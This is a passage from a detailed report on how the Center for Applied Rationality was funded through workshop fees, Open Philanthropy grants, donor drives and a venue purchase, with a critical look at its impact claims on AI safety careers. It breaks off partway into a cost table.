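# How the Center for Applied Rationality has been funded: workshop fees, donors, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund

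## What CFAR sells and how much workshop fees bring in

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) is a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that runs residential workshops on reasoning and decision-making. It held about sixty of them between 2012 and early 2020, stopped for most of five years, and resumed in 2025. Participants pay up to several thousand dollars each, but from 2017 to 2019 their fees made up only 4% to 16% of CFAR's yearly revenue. Most of the rest came from people and foundations worried about advanced AI, who hoped the workshops would lead capable people to work on the problem.

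CFAR began among the readers of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on risks from AI. In CFAR's *Applied Rationality Workshops*, the staff write that some of the founders were "extreme fans" of the Sequences, Yudkowsky's long series of essays on clear thinking, and of his Harry Potter novel on the same theme. Anna Salamon, Julia Galef, Valentine Smith and Andrew Critch founded the organisation in 2012, according to the EA Forum's *Center for Applied Rationality* entry, though its tax return gives 2011 as the year the legal entity was formed. It was first named the Feynman Foundation, according to the *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*. CFAR went on to recruit for MIRI, and many of its donors gave for that reason.

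### The workshop

A standard workshop lasts four and a half days, usually from a Wednesday evening to a Sunday night, in a house where almost everyone also sleeps and eats. In CFAR's *Sample Schedule*, participants write a "bugs list" of problems in their lives on the first evening, and later sessions use that list for practice. One class, Inner Simulator, trains people to consult what they really expect to happen, which may differ from what they tell themselves. Another teaches trigger-action plans, in which a person picks a cue and a specific action to take whenever it appears. CFAR wrote in late 2025 that workshops have roughly eight hours of class a day, mostly in groups of about eight, and that the classes exist partly to start conversations over meals and into the night.

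CFAR says in its FAQ that the median age of participants is 25 and that half are between 22 and 30. It lists scientists, software developers, entrepreneurs, nurses and students among them. Applicants first have a short interview, mainly to check whether the format suits them.

The pandemic stopped in-person events in 2020, and the pause outlasted it. CFAR (2025) says its first period ended when it declared "narrative bankruptcy". Salamon, now its executive director, had come to doubt how she got large numbers of people to share one picture of the world, both at CFAR and in recruiting for MIRI. Apart from four workshops in the Czech Republic in 2022 and some small pilots, little happened until June 2025, when CFAR scheduled a three-day "mini" workshop inside a larger summer camp. Two full-length workshops followed, in California in November 2025 and near Austin, Texas, in January 2026. CFAR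 then scheduled another for 30 September 2026, and Davis Kingsley and Preston Greene (2026) announced the next, for March 2027, in *Upcoming CFAR Workshop*.

### What a place costs

Throughout its first period, CFAR charged $3,900 for a workshop. In an early notice, *New applied rationality workshops (April, May, and July)*, CFAR offered three days of classes at that price, with six hours of classes a day in groups of four to six. In another notice, it advertised about 25 places at the same price, with "limited financial aid". In October 2014, it tested a cheaper version that lasted a day and a half.

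CFAR wrote in its December 2025 fundraising post that a significant part of its workshop revenue had come from effective altruists, people who try to do the most good they can with their money and careers. They had heard that the workshops would make them better at this, and perhaps that CFAR was itself a cause worth supporting, so they were more willing to pay the workshop fee. In the same post, CFAR drops that pitch and presents the workshop as a gathering of hobbyists. Salamon writes that she does not know whether this will bring in enough money.

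When the workshops resumed, CFAR replaced the flat price with a sliding scale. In September 2025 the top price was $5,000, for people earning more than $170,000 a year, and the bottom price was $2,000, for anyone under 25 or earning less than $75,000. People who could not afford $2,000 could apply for financial aid. By mid-2026 the range was $1,900 to $4,900, and the income threshold for the top price was $175,000 plus $25,000 for each dependent. Even the top price is lower in real terms than the old flat price, since CFAR estimates that $3,900 at the start of its first period equals roughly $5,500 today.

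The fee covers classes, a shared room, all meals, a printed handbook and four coaching calls afterwards. Participants who regret coming can get a refund. CFAR also sets aside scholarship money for each workshop, and many college students use it. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, paid for some scholarships in earlier years.

The most a workshop can earn follows from its size. In an application on Manifund, a website where charitable projects raise money, CFAR planned for about 25 paying participants, 7 staff and 5 volunteers. At the 2026 prices, then:

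- 25 guests at the top price bring in 25 × $4,900 = $122,500.
- 25 guests at the bottom price bring in 25 × $1,900 = $47,500.
- If 10 pay the bottom price and 15 the top, the total is $19,000 + $73,500 = $92,500.

The mixed case is probably more realistic, but it may still overstate fee income. The median age is 25, so many participants would qualify for the lowest price on age alone, and the calculation doesn't account for scholarships or refunds.

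CFAR's workshop costs include housing and food for about 37 people, 12 of whom pay nothing, as well as hourly pay for instructors and flights for some of them. CFAR has not published a full budget for any workshop, but it said in December 2025 that one with 25 guests paying full price would make a profit. Full price was then $5,000, so the cost must have been under $125,000. The November 2025 workshop nevertheless lost about $28,400.

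CFAR uses "profit" in a narrow sense. It set its 2025 prices to cover a workshop's marginal cost, meaning the spending that would not occur without the workshop, and "a little bit" of the cost of having an organisation at all. CFAR has to pay for bookkeeping, the upkeep of its venue and months of testing classes on volunteers whether or not anyone attends a workshop. A workshop can therefore be profitable by CFAR's definition while donors still cover most of those costs.

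Workshop income also depends on group size. CFAR limited its early workshops to 25 guests, raised the number to 40 once the curriculum had settled, and has since returned to 25 because small classes make it easier to develop new material. At the old price, 40 full-paying guests would have brought in $156,000, compared with $97,500 for 25.

### Programs with another payer

CFAR charged no one to attend its four Czech workshops in autumn 2022. It has since said that the funding environment was different when it planned them, and that running standard workshops for free now seems imprudent.

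In other cases, an organisation that wanted an event paid for it. From 2018, CFAR and MIRI ran AI Risk for Computer Scientists (AIRCS), a series of workshops through which MIRI looked for researchers to hire. CFAR also worked on the MIRI Summer Fellows Program. In an informal overview of its finances from December 2019, CFAR expected MIRI to reimburse it about $215,000 for the two programs. That is about as much as CFAR earned from workshops in the first eleven months of the year, so by then MIRI was roughly as important a customer as the paying public.

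The reimbursements are also hard to classify as either earned or donated money. MIRI was buying a service, but it was itself a charity funded by donations, many of them from people who shared the AI concerns of CFAR's own donors. CFAR does not say whether its "workshop revenue" for 2019 includes any earlier payments from MIRI. If it does, members of the public paid even less than the figures below suggest.

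### Fees in the accounts

American charities file a public tax return each year, Form 990, which reports gifts and grants separately from program income, the money earned by providing services. CFAR tells guests that they cannot deduct the workshop fee from their taxes because the whole payment buys a service. Workshop fees are therefore reported as program income.

CFAR's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2018 lists $140,171 on that line, and $306,313 for the year before. The audited accounts have the same two amounts. For 2019, the best figure is CFAR's own statement that workshops supplied 16% of the roughly $1.5 million it had received by 1 December.

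| Year | Workshop revenue | Total revenue | Share | Basis of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $306,313 | $2,106,184 | 15% | Tax return |
| 2018 | $140,171 | $3,858,875 | 4% | Tax return |
| 2018 | $140,171 | about $2.2 million | 6% | CFAR's overview |
| 2019, to 1 December | about $240,000 | about $1.5 million | 16% | CFAR's overview |

The dollar amounts are a better guide than the percentages, which are not strictly comparable because the tax return covers several projects that the overview leaves out. The 2018 revenue equals 36 full-price tickets at $3,900 each, fewer than a single 40-person workshop could have sold. CFAR gives no reason for the drop from 2017. It started AIRCS and bought a venue in 2018, and either could have taken staff time away from paid workshops, but that is a guess.

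The pattern is similar over a longer period. According to the five-year totals in its 2018 return, CFAR took in $1,026,737 from its activities and $8,755,264 in gifts and grants from 2014 to 2018. Earned money was a little over a tenth of the combined total.

At its size in those years, CFAR could not have closed the gap between its fees and its spending by selling more workshop places. It spent about $1.4 million in the first ten months of 2019. To cover that from fees, it would have needed about 359 participants paying the full $3,900, enough to fill more than fourteen workshops of 25 people, and the extra workshops would have added to its costs.

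This makes it hard to accept the statement in CFAR's FAQ that the workshop price pays for the workshop and for "approximately half of CFAR's operating expenses". The accounts for 2017 to 2019 show nothing close to that, and the November 2025 workshop did not cover even its own costs. The statement may be left over from an earlier version of the FAQ, since the same page still gives the number of alumni as "over 1000", while CFAR elsewhere counts 1,317.

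### Two revenue totals for 2018

CFAR's total revenue for 2018 is $3.9 million in its audited accounts but about $2.2 million in its overview. The difference of about $1.7 million is more than CFAR received in the first eleven months of 2019. Revenue in the tax return is about $55,000 lower than in the audit, but expenses are lower by the same amount, so the surplus is identical.

Part of the income in CFAR's 2018 audit and tax return came from three projects it hosted: the discussion website LessWrong, and SPARC and ESPR, two summer programs for mathematically gifted teenagers. These projects were legally part of CFAR but raised and managed their own money. CFAR excluded them from the overview because it wanted to describe only its own finances there.

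Timing may account for more. Under American accounting rules, a charity records an unconditional promise of money as revenue in the year the donor makes it, even if the cash arrives later. If a foundation promised $400,000 in 2018 and paid half that year and half the next, the audited accounts would show $400,000 of revenue in 2018 and none in 2019, while a tally of cash received would show $200,000 in each year. CFAR's overview refers to money it had "received", which suggests that it counted cash, although CFAR did not explain its method.

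Grants booked before they were paid can explain at most about $0.8 million of the gap. Unpaid grants are reported on a single line of the balance sheet, and no asset line on the return except property exceeded $783,518 at the end of 2018.

Expenses give a rough idea of how much of the revenue gap the hosted projects explain. CFAR said it spent about $2.6 million of its own in 2018, around 40% of it on buying and renovating the venue. Formal accounts don't count buying a building as an expense, because the charity still owns what it paid for. (This is also why CFAR's overview shows it spending $0.4 million more than it took in that year, while the tax return shows a surplus of $1.5 million.) Without the venue, CFAR's own spending comes to about $1.6 million. The tax return lists total expenses of $2.3 million, which leaves roughly $0.8 million for the hosted projects, or less if some of the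 renovation also counted as an expense. If the projects raised about as much as they spent, they explain a similar amount of the revenue gap.

The high ends of the two estimates add up to nearly $1.6 million, and rounding in CFAR's figures could account for the remainder, but both estimates are unlikely to be that high at once. The hosted projects may also have raised well over what they spent that year, which would close the gap, but CFAR's overview gave no amount for them and Form 990 has no separate line for such projects. The $2.2 million figure better reflects what CFAR had for its own work in 2018. The larger total is correct for the legal entity, but it makes CFAR look richer and less dependent on workshop fees than it was.

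## Open Philanthropy's grants and the case from AI safety talent

Much of the donated money came from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded mostly by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. It was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It gave CFAR $2.41 million in three general support grants, which CFAR could spend on anything within its mission: $1,035,000 over two years in July 2016, $1,000,000 over two years in January 2018, and $375,000 in February 2020. The 2018 grant came to $500,000 a year, a little under a third of what CFAR spent on its own work in 2018, excluding its venue.

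Open Philanthropy also funded SPARC and ESPR, summer programs for teenagers. CFAR received these grants, but the money was for the camps, not the adult workshops. The dates below come from the *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*, except the last, which comes from the grant's title.

| Date | Program | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| May 2016 | SPARC | $304,000 |
| May 2017 | ESPR | $340,000 |
| January 2018 | SPARC | $560,000 |
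| 2022 | SPARC | $700,000 |

These four grants come to $1,904,000. The two kinds of grant overlap slightly, because the 2016 general support included $120,000 for EuroSPARC, a pilot camp in Europe. The EA Forum entry on CFAR gives a combined total for both kinds of "over 3.5 million" from Open Philanthropy by June 2022. That is consistent with the $3,614,000 in grants made up to February 2020, a third of which went to the camps.

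### The reasoning behind the 2016 grant

In its explanation of the 2016 grant, Open Philanthropy wrote that CFAR's management and operations fell below the standard it normally expected of grantees, and that it had seen only limited improvement over the previous two years. It based this view on conversations with CFAR's staff and other people who knew the organisation.

Open Philanthropy funded CFAR anyway because it wanted more talented people to work on the causes it cared about, AI risk in particular, and believed that CFAR's workshops had already brought some in, either by introducing them to effective altruism or by strengthening their existing ties to it. It also understood that a lack of money was holding CFAR back, and that CFAR thought it could use new funding to fix its weaknesses. If so, a grant could make CFAR better run and help it bring in more people.

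Open Philanthropy gave three examples of CFAR's past successes, but described them only as plausible. Conversations with CFAR and comments by the physicist Max Tegmark suggested that the workshops had played a significant role in the founding of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI and other existential risks. The MIRI Summer Fellows Program, a three-week training for prospective AI safety researchers that CFAR ran in 2015, appeared to have found new researchers for MIRI. The founder of Wave, a startup that lowers the fees for sending money abroad, described CFAR as influential in the company's success.

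Wave has nothing to do with AI, so the case for AI talent depended on the other two examples, and the MIRI example soon became much weaker. When Open Philanthropy decided on the grant, it guessed that finding researchers for MIRI might be quite valuable. By the time it published its reasons, it had evaluated MIRI and reached a "substantially lower estimate" of that value, though it remained quite unsure. It also saw a risk that CFAR would mainly attract people with no background in AI or machine learning, and it did not know how much they would contribute.

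### A talent grant spent on administration

CFAR planned to use the money as follows:

| Purpose | First year | Second year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisational improvements | $360,000 | $360,000 | $720,000 |
| EuroSPARC 2016 | $120,000 | none | $120,000 |
| Workshop scholarships | $100,000 | none | $100,000 |
| Half of a new staff post | $47,500 | $47,500 | $95,000 |
| Total | $627,500 | $407,500 | $1,035,000 |

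About 70% of the grant was for organisational improvements, which included higher salaries, outside accountants, an executive assistant and an operations employee. The operations post was split between CFAR's operations and SPARC's logistics, and the separate SPARC grant paid for half of it. CFAR also wanted its senior staff to spend less time on sales.

This follows from the argument about talent, because Open Philanthropy thought the workshops plausibly worked already and that the organisation around them was the weak part. It also thought other donors were unlikely to fund improvements on this scale, particularly after a poor fundraiser in the winter of 2015 left CFAR with very small reserves. Senior staff time also mattered to recruitment. In several of the career changes CFAR later described, a conversation with one of its staff had helped the person decide.

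Only the scholarship and EuroSPARC grants paid directly for people to attend events. EuroSPARC was a free eight-day program with 10 instructors for roughly 20 students, and Open Philanthropy thought it would probably not run that year without the grant. For the scholarships, Open Philanthropy planned to ask how impressive the recipients were and how likely they would have been to attend without the money.

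### Milestones and the 2018 renewal

Open Philanthropy hoped that by the end of the first year CFAR would be much more effective, and that alumni would be doing highly impactful work and giving CFAR some of the credit. When deciding whether to renew its support, it would consider milestones that CFAR had set for itself. CFAR was to publish measures of its impact, especially significant changes in alumni's plans. It was also to improve its accounts, report quarterly to its supporters and board, post annual reviews and plans on its website, and build closer relationships with its top donors. Open Philanthropy might also continue its support if CFAR missed these targets but achieved something important that neither had foreseen.

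CFAR published a set of case studies in January 2017 and an impact report on 16 December 2017. Open Philanthropy renewed its support a month later. Its *Center for Applied Rationality — General Support (2018)* (2018) states that CFAR had "largely met its milestones for organizational improvement", but does not discuss the milestones individually. CFAR may have missed at least one, since the *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality* reports that no annual review for 2016 could be found.

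With the renewal, Open Philanthropy also changed how it would judge CFAR, looking primarily at whether CFAR provided adequate evidence that its programs had improved people's careers. Such evidence has to show how much more good each person's new career does than the old one would have done, and how likely the person was to make the change without CFAR.

### What participants reported about themselves

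CFAR's most careful published study tests whether people change after a workshop, though it addresses neither question directly. *2015 Longitudinal Study* (Keys, 2015) compared participants' survey answers from about a week before their workshop with their answers roughly a year later. Of 196 people who filled in the first survey, 135 completed the second. All had attended workshops between February 2014 and April 2015.

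The study had no control group. Keys, a research associate at CFAR, explained that a proper control group would have meant finding people who wanted to attend and keeping them away for a year. CFAR had run a randomised trial in 2012, which showed gains in emotional stability and in people's confidence that they could solve their problems. But it had few participants and many outcome measures, so some gains could easily have appeared by chance.

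Keys expressed each change in standard deviations of the scores before the workshop. On this scale, a gain of 0.3 would lift someone from the 50th percentile of the original group to the 62nd. The largest gains were in using effective approaches to projects (0.45), in feeling that emotions help more than they hinder (0.41) and in satisfaction with work or study (0.36). Conscientiousness rose by 0.24 and happiness by 0.19. Participants also said they picked up a useful new technique every 59 days, compared with every 98 days before. Their income, working hours and scores on questions about reasoning errors did not change. However, most of the reasoning questions had too few answers to detect any bias in the group even at the start.

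*No standard metric for CFAR workshops?* criticized CFAR for using its own measure instead of well-validated psychological ones, such as neuroticism and conscientiousness. This is partly mistaken, since Keys had used a standard personality inventory and found modest improvements on both traits. The post also asked for Raven's Matrices, a test of abstract reasoning, which Keys did not use.

A more serious worry is that participants rated themselves. Keys replied that the same people answered the same questions twice, so any habit of giving flattering answers should largely cancel out. He conceded that this reply is weaker where the workshop itself teaches people which answer is desirable, as with planning for obstacles and making use of one's emotions, which bear on the two largest gains in the study.

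His answer on missing responses is stronger. He estimated that the composite gain would have fallen only from 0.54 to 0.51 if everyone had replied. (The composite uses a different scale from the individual results.) At the two most recent workshops, CFAR followed up with people until 88% had answered, and the average gain there was also 0.54.

Participants might also have improved without CFAR. Keys pointed out that conscientiousness normally rises by only about 0.03 a year at that age, and that people who answered after a longer gap had not improved more. But people may book a workshop when they feel stuck, and then recover on their own. Keys responded to this concern with a poll of five CFAR staff members, who guessed on average that participants arrive at a slightly better point than usual, but five guesses from the organisers are a poor substitute for a control group. The problem is worse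 for career changes, because someone already thinking of changing jobs has a good reason to attend.

### Careers in AI safety

For its January 2017 case studies, CFAR (2017) asked alumni what they would probably have done if they had never come across it. Their answers vary a good deal:

- Patrick LaVictoire, a researcher at MIRI, thought that CFAR had raised his chance of working there from about 30% to about 60%.
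- Jessica Taylor, who led MIRI's machine learning agenda, put the chance that she would never have joined without CFAR at between 10% and 50%.
- Scott Garrabrant, who led its work on assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, thought he would most likely have joined half a year later.

If LaVictoire's numbers are right, CFAR about doubled his chance of joining MIRI, so it deserves about half the credit for his move. By the same reasoning, Taylor counts as between a tenth and a half of a recruit, plus whatever MIRI gained from having her sooner. Counting all three as full recruits would considerably overstate CFAR's effect. MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares, estimated a different benefit, attributing 5–10% of MIRI's research output to staff having become more effective through CFAR.

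CFAR's contribution to the Future of Life Institute is harder to assess. Four of the institute's five founders were CFAR alumni, and its January 2015 conference led to a $10 million grant from Elon Musk for AI safety research. CFAR traced its influence through a Boston community that had grown more active after members attended workshops, and through a group house where one founder, Victoria Krakovna, met two of the others. Krakovna guessed that without that community the institute probably would not have taken the form it did. Some of the founders would most likely have started another project on existential risk. CFAR may have contributed to the institute's very large effect, but it did so indirectly, and the people estimating its share had all been close to CFAR.

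The case studies were also a selection of successes. In its impact report, CFAR (2017) tried to count successes across all 894 alumni. Its staff read survey answers and marked someone as having an "increase in expected impact" if the person was on a high-impact path, that path was substantially better than the old one, and CFAR had played a significant role in the change. They found 159 such people, or 18%. Only 15 of them had worked at or with MIRI. Another 28 had taken concrete steps towards a technical career in AI safety but had no job or track record in it yet. The count also included 32 people whose main contribution was donations, and 13 who had gone on to work with CFAR itself or its summer programs.

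The true number could be higher, because about half the alumni did not answer and many others gave too little detail to classify. But the total depends on CFAR's own judgement of what counts as high impact, and on alumni's guesses about what caused their choices.

CFAR then looked more closely at 29 of its most successful alumni and wrote profiles of 22. Its interviewers asked what "counterfactual you" would be doing, partly to counter politeness, since people like to think they would have done something valuable anyway. They also asked about other influences. CFAR judged that for 13 of the 22, the gain was worth at least as much as a new hire at an effective altruist organisation. It kept the profiles private because they held personal details, so outsiders cannot check that judgement. It also left out five people whose paths it seemed not to have affected much, so the 22 profiles cannot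 show how often the workshops made a difference.

Twelve of the 22 people worked directly on AI safety. All twelve knew about the subject before they came to CFAR, and for eight it was already a major focus. Across the whole survey, 32% of people with earlier ties to effective altruism or the rationalist community were counted as having higher impact, compared with 14% of the rest. By CFAR's rough scoring, programs specifically about AI had about 3.3 times as much impact per participant as ordinary workshops.

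This suggests that CFAR mostly helped interested people commit sooner or more fully, and seldom turned people new to the subject into researchers. That can still help a small field a lot, but it makes it more likely that many of them would have entered the field without CFAR. CFAR acknowledged that its predictors might not be causes, and that its interviews could miss people it had drawn away from better work.

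Two years later, CFAR (2019) counted 66 researchers working on technical AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind and two university centres. Of these, 38 had attended a CFAR workshop of some kind. Attendance is weak evidence that the workshops affected their careers, since CFAR had run at least one for researchers already at MIRI. CFAR believed its workshops had played "some non-trivial causal role" in the careers of 15 of the 66, or 23%. That is a large share for one small nonprofit, although "non-trivial" could cover anything from a modest push to a decisive one.

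AIRCS, the workshop series that CFAR ran with MIRI, had more direct results. By December 2019, 12 of its graduates had taken jobs or internships in technical safety research, and CFAR thought the workshops had mattered in nine of those cases. MIRI had hired six graduates. Three of the 12 had since left their positions, two of which were internships.

CFAR acknowledged that these numbers had limits, since neither its staff nor its participants were good at predicting what would have happened without it. It also said that its work had disproportionately benefited MIRI, and that anyone who thought little of MIRI's research should think less of CFAR's impact too. Open Philanthropy had already lowered its estimate of CFAR's benefit to MIRI. Adam Scholl, the CFAR instructor who wrote the update, guessed that about half of CFAR's impact lay outside career changes, for instance in helping people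 reason about existential risk. A test of career changes would miss any such impact, but CFAR had less evidence for it.

### Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey

Open Philanthropy gathered its own evidence between September and November 2020 by surveying 217 people, most of whom it or its advisers expected to have valuable careers in work on the long-term future, which includes AI risk. This design has an advantage over CFAR's because it starts with people in the field and asks what helped them, whether or not they had any connection with CFAR. Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways* placed CFAR in a "second tier" of influences, along with OpenAI and LessWrong. The top group included the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, local and university effective altruism groups, and the writings of Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

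CFAR's rank depended on the question. When asked to name the few things in their lives that had most increased their positive impact, fewer than 16 of the 217 respondents mentioned CFAR, but it still ranked fourth in Open Philanthropy's analysis. Answers ranged from medical school to a supportive family, so even the most common ones were rare. Open Philanthropy split the credit equally for programs that CFAR and MIRI ran together, as Salamon had recommended.

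Rose noted that the survey consisted mainly of success stories and would miss people whom these organisations had put off entirely. That matters for CFAR because respondents tended to report more negative feelings and effects from rationalist organisations and writings than from others, though with exceptions. The rankings also ignored cost, so they cannot show whether CFAR was a better use of money than the groups above or below it. The survey was not fully independent of the organisations it covered either, since Open Philanthropy had taken advice on the design from leaders of several of them, including CFAR. Even so, it is the best evidence that CFAR mattered to a fair number of people in the field, because most of the earlier figures came from CFAR's own staff.

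### The end of general support

The survey came too late to explain why Open Philanthropy ended its general support for CFAR. *Center for Applied Rationality — General Support (2020)* (2020), from Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation Good Ventures, dates the last general grant to February 2020. Open Philanthropy called the $375,000 an "exit grant", a final payment that gives an organisation time to find other funders, and said it would provide about one year of operating support. Open Philanthropy cannot have meant CFAR's whole budget, since CFAR had spent more than three times that amount in 2019. The grant was three-quarters of the $500,000 a year that CFAR had been receiving, so it was probably a somewhat reduced version of Open Philanthropy's usual contribution.

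Open Philanthropy gave no reason for the exit when it published the grant. It repeated, almost word for word, its 2018 description of why the workshops interested it. In December 2019, two months before the exit grant, CFAR had written that its long-term institutional funding was uncertain, without naming a funder. It also held a public question session on LessWrong that month, titled *We run the Center for Applied Rationality, AMA*. In the opening threads, staff discussed CFAR's purpose, its teaching methods and whether its instructors had read the Sequences, but not Open Philanthropy's support.

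Open Philanthropy's lower estimate of MIRI's value may be part of the explanation, but it cannot be all of it, because Open Philanthropy had reached that estimate before giving CFAR another $1 million in 2018. Weak evidence of CFAR's effect on careers fits the timing better. Open Philanthropy had made that effect the main test of the 2018 grant, and as the grant ran out, CFAR admitted that it had been "really quite bad at explaining its goals", including to funders. This is still a guess, and Open Philanthropy has since warned, in a general note about its grants, against inferring its reasons from a decision not to fund someone. Its 2022 grant for SPARC, with CFAR still the named recipient, shows that it remained willing to fund a CFAR program it wanted.

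## Individual donors and the purchase of the Bodega Bay venue

As well as receiving grants, CFAR asked individual supporters for money every winter, mostly through posts on LessWrong. The *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality* dates the 2013, 2014 and 2015 appeals to the last days of December, and the 2017 appeal to 16 December. Donations kept arriving in January, so the money from one drive could fall into two tax years, and the yearly accounts do not show what each drive raised. The figures below, from CFAR's tax returns, show how little it had in reserve. Net assets are what it owned minus what it owed.

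| Year | Gifts and grants | Spending | Net assets at year end | Equivalent in spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | $346,064 | $644,478 | $3,727 | 2 days |
| 2014 | $857,842 | $817,941 | $127,948 | 1.9 months |
| 2015 | $661,491 | $920,414 | $121,177 | 1.6 months |
| 2016 | $1,724,513 | $1,311,803 | $820,505 | 7.5 months |
| 2017 | $1,792,753 | $1,800,171 | $1,132,019 | 7.5 months |

CFAR was small enough that a few large gifts could matter a great deal. Under the 2013 appeal, *Why CFAR*, one reader reported giving $40,000, more than a tenth of all the gifts and grants CFAR recorded that year. For the next winter's drive, other donors had pledged to match up to $120,000 in gifts, so meeting this challenge would have brought in $240,000. *CFAR fundraiser far from filled; 4 days remaining*, posted in late January 2015, reported that the drive had reached about a third of its target. The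 post offered readers at least two write-ups of unpublished rationality techniques if they met the challenge.

Open Philanthropy later described the winter 2015 fundraising drive as poor. CFAR does not seem to have published a total for it. Gifts and grants had already fallen by almost $200,000 during 2015, even though the Future of Life Institute had recommended a grant of $111,757 that year for a workshop for promising AI students. CFAR therefore began 2016 with enough money to cover about seven weeks of spending. Its recovery that year was due much more to Open Philanthropy's first grants than to individual donors.

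### From rationality to AI risk

In January 2015, CFAR was still asking people to support "the growth of rationality in the world". Later that year it ran the MIRI Summer Fellows Program and received the grant for the AI students' workshop, but it had not yet declared AI safety its focus.

That changed in December 2016, when Salamon published two posts on LessWrong about CFAR's new focus on AI safety. In the second, she discussed what supporters had valued in "cause neutrality", the idea that CFAR would teach people to think well whatever cause they went on to work for. Julia Galef stepped down as president at the end of that year and moved to a small spin-off project that Salamon said "will not have opinions on AI".

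The change may have driven away some donors who wanted the general version, but total donations do not appear to have collapsed. The 2016 drive raised roughly $400,000, judging by a remark in the next year's appeal that raising the same amount again would leave CFAR about $340,000 short of a $740,000 target. The 2017 drive raised nearly twice as much as the 2016 drive.

### The 2017 drive

CFAR (2017) centered its fundraising appeal on "special programs". Some were for people who might work on AI safety, and others gave alumni more advanced training. CFAR often had to offer them free because it wanted the strongest candidates, whether or not they could pay. Its ideal schedule for 2018 had 27 major programs, only two of which were standard paid workshops. Seven were to be Workshops for AI Safety Strategy, for people who wanted to help with AI safety without doing technical research.

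CFAR estimated that this plan would cost about $1.2 million: $640,000 for payroll, $130,000 for office space and supplies, and $380,000 for the programs, excluding staff time. It hoped for an institutional grant of at least $400,000 and expected $60,000 in profit from the two paid workshops. Individual donors were to supply the other $740,000.

If donors gave only as much as the year before, CFAR would have to earn the difference. It estimated it would then run about nine paid workshops, each making $30,000, and about 11 special programs instead of the 24 it had planned. By its own scoring, CFAR would do about 55% as much good that year as in the ideal one.

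Pete Michaud, then executive director, summed this up by telling donors that 28% more money than last year would deliver 45% more impact. Both percentages are wrong on CFAR's own numbers. Going from $400,000 to $740,000 is an increase of 85% (the $340,000 gap is 28% of the whole budget), and going from 55% to 100% of the ideal is an increase of 82%. The appeal also promised a 275% increase in impact over 2017, but the calculation behind it gives 2.75 times the 2017 level, which is an increase of 175%. The first two mistakes roughly cancel out, because the correct percentage increases in money and impact are about equal.

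Salamon made that proportionality her main argument. In a comment on *CFAR 2017 Retrospective* (2017), she wrote that the good CFAR did seemed "almost linear" in the number of free programs it could run, because those could target AI work, and that this number was more or less linear in donations. She limited the claim to the range of donations CFAR might plausibly receive, and elsewhere made an exception for the jump from buying a venue.

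More donations could plausibly have led to more programs, because CFAR's staff were already on the payroll and donations let them spend their time on people who could not or would not pay. An extra $340,000 would have paid for 13 more special programs, at about $26,000 each, including the profit lost by running fewer paid workshops. Staff time would eventually have limited how many programs donations could add, but CFAR thought it could manage the planned number.

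The evidence that more programs would do proportionally more good is much weaker, because CFAR assumed this. In a footnote, Michaud considered whether the seventh AI strategy workshop of the year would draw weaker candidates than the first. He thought practice might make up for it, decided to "call this a wash", and gave every extra program the average impact of past ones, so his estimate of impact rises in a straight line with the number of programs. He suggested that sceptical readers multiply the estimates by about 0.8. There was some reason for scepticism, since CFAR had tried to run six workshops in a row earlier in 2017 and filled only five, although it found free programs easier to fill.

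Salamon invited questions and said she knew of no good way to establish the claim. One reader asked whether CFAR was looking for a venue only within a day's drive of the Bay Area, then found the answer in CFAR's venue update. The venue also mattered to the supporter who wrote *The Story CFAR*. This person had known many of CFAR's staff for years, trusted them, and thought a good fundraiser would let CFAR buy a permanent home.

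CFAR announced on 10 January 2018 that it had raised $759,829, and in February it gave the total as $768,000. Open Philanthropy renewed its support the same January at $500,000 a year, more than the institutional grant in the plan. But CFAR did not follow the schedule closely. By May, according to CFAR's *May Newsletter*, it had run two standard workshops and scheduled a third. Its new AI events were two workshops for programmers, and the newsletter lists no past or planned AI strategy workshops.

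### Why CFAR wanted to own a building

CFAR had been looking for a building for more than a year. In an update published with the 2017 appeal, CFAR (2017) said it had spent almost $500,000 of the roughly $1.5 million it took in that year on renting workshop venues, its largest expense after payroll. It paid an average of about $41,000 a month for about ten workshop days, or about $4,100 a day before food or supplies. Staff also spent around 80 hours per workshop setting up and clearing away.

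The house it had found was the Bay Hill Mansion, a former bed and breakfast in Bodega Bay, on the coast north of San Francisco. CFAR expected a mortgage and maintenance to cost about $10,000 a month, and possibly as little as $6,000, for use of the house every day. It published three estimates of the saving:

- About $380,000 a year, from comparing the rent with the expected monthly cost.
- About $600,000 a year, after adding staff time and a one-third increase in the number of workshops.
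- $315,000 a year, in May 2018, for the same number of workshops as in 2017.

The last of the three figures is the most useful. The $600,000 figure includes rent for extra workshops that CFAR might never have held in rented houses. None of the three figures includes the down payment.

### The purchase

By its December 2017 update, CFAR had agreed terms with the owners but did not yet have the money, and it warned that the financing could still "implode the deal". Adam Scholl had done most of the searching over the previous six months, and unsuitable septic systems and hostile neighbours had ruled out other houses. CFAR announced in February 2018 that it had acquired the venue, and reported in August that the house was "up and running" after some months of renovation.

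The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a nonprofit that supports work on existential risk, gave CFAR $800,000 for the down payment on the house, as part of general support that made up about half of the $2.2 million CFAR received in 2018. Individual donors' gifts therefore paid for programs to hold in the house rather than for the house itself. CFAR's audited accounts record the property at $1,734,000. CFAR paid $784,000 of this in cash and borrowed the other $950,000 at 5.6% interest.

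CFAR put the purchase and renovation at about 40% of the $2.6 million it spent in 2018, or roughly $1,040,000. Subtracting the cash part of the price leaves about $256,000 for renovation, furnishing and other purchase costs. Because the 40% is rounded, the $256,000 could be off by tens of thousands of dollars.

### Whether it saved money

CFAR's venue and lodging costs fell by $264,138, from $565,477 in 2017 to $301,339 in 2018, according to its audited accounts. Owning a house added new costs, and the estimates below assume that CFAR owned it for eight months of 2018. The maintenance estimate is CFAR's forecast of $10,000 a month minus the loan payment. The estimate for depreciation, the yearly allowance for a building wearing out, is based on CFAR's 2020 tax return. CFAR had written off $72,250 by the end of 2019, which is exactly 20 months of depreciation if it was spreading the full price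 over 40 years.

| Item | 2018 |
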